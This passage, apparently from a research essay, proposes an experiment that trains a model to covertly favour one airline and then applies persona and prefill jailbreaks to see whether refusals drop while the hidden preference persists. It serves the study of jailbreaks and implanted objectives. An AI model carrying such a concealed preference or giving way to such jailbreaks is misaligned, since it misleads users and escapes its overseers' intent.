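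Researchers could test both arguments using models with known objectives. They could train a model to pursue a harmless aim across many tasks, such as favouring one airline whenever travel comes up, and then apply several kinds of jailbreak. They would count how often the model answered harmful requests and how often it still favoured the airline in later, unrelated conversations. If refusals fell sharply but the preference persisted, the jailbreak would have left a separate objective intact. If a persona jailbreak removed the preference but a prefill did not, that would support the persona account, at least for aims acquired in this way.
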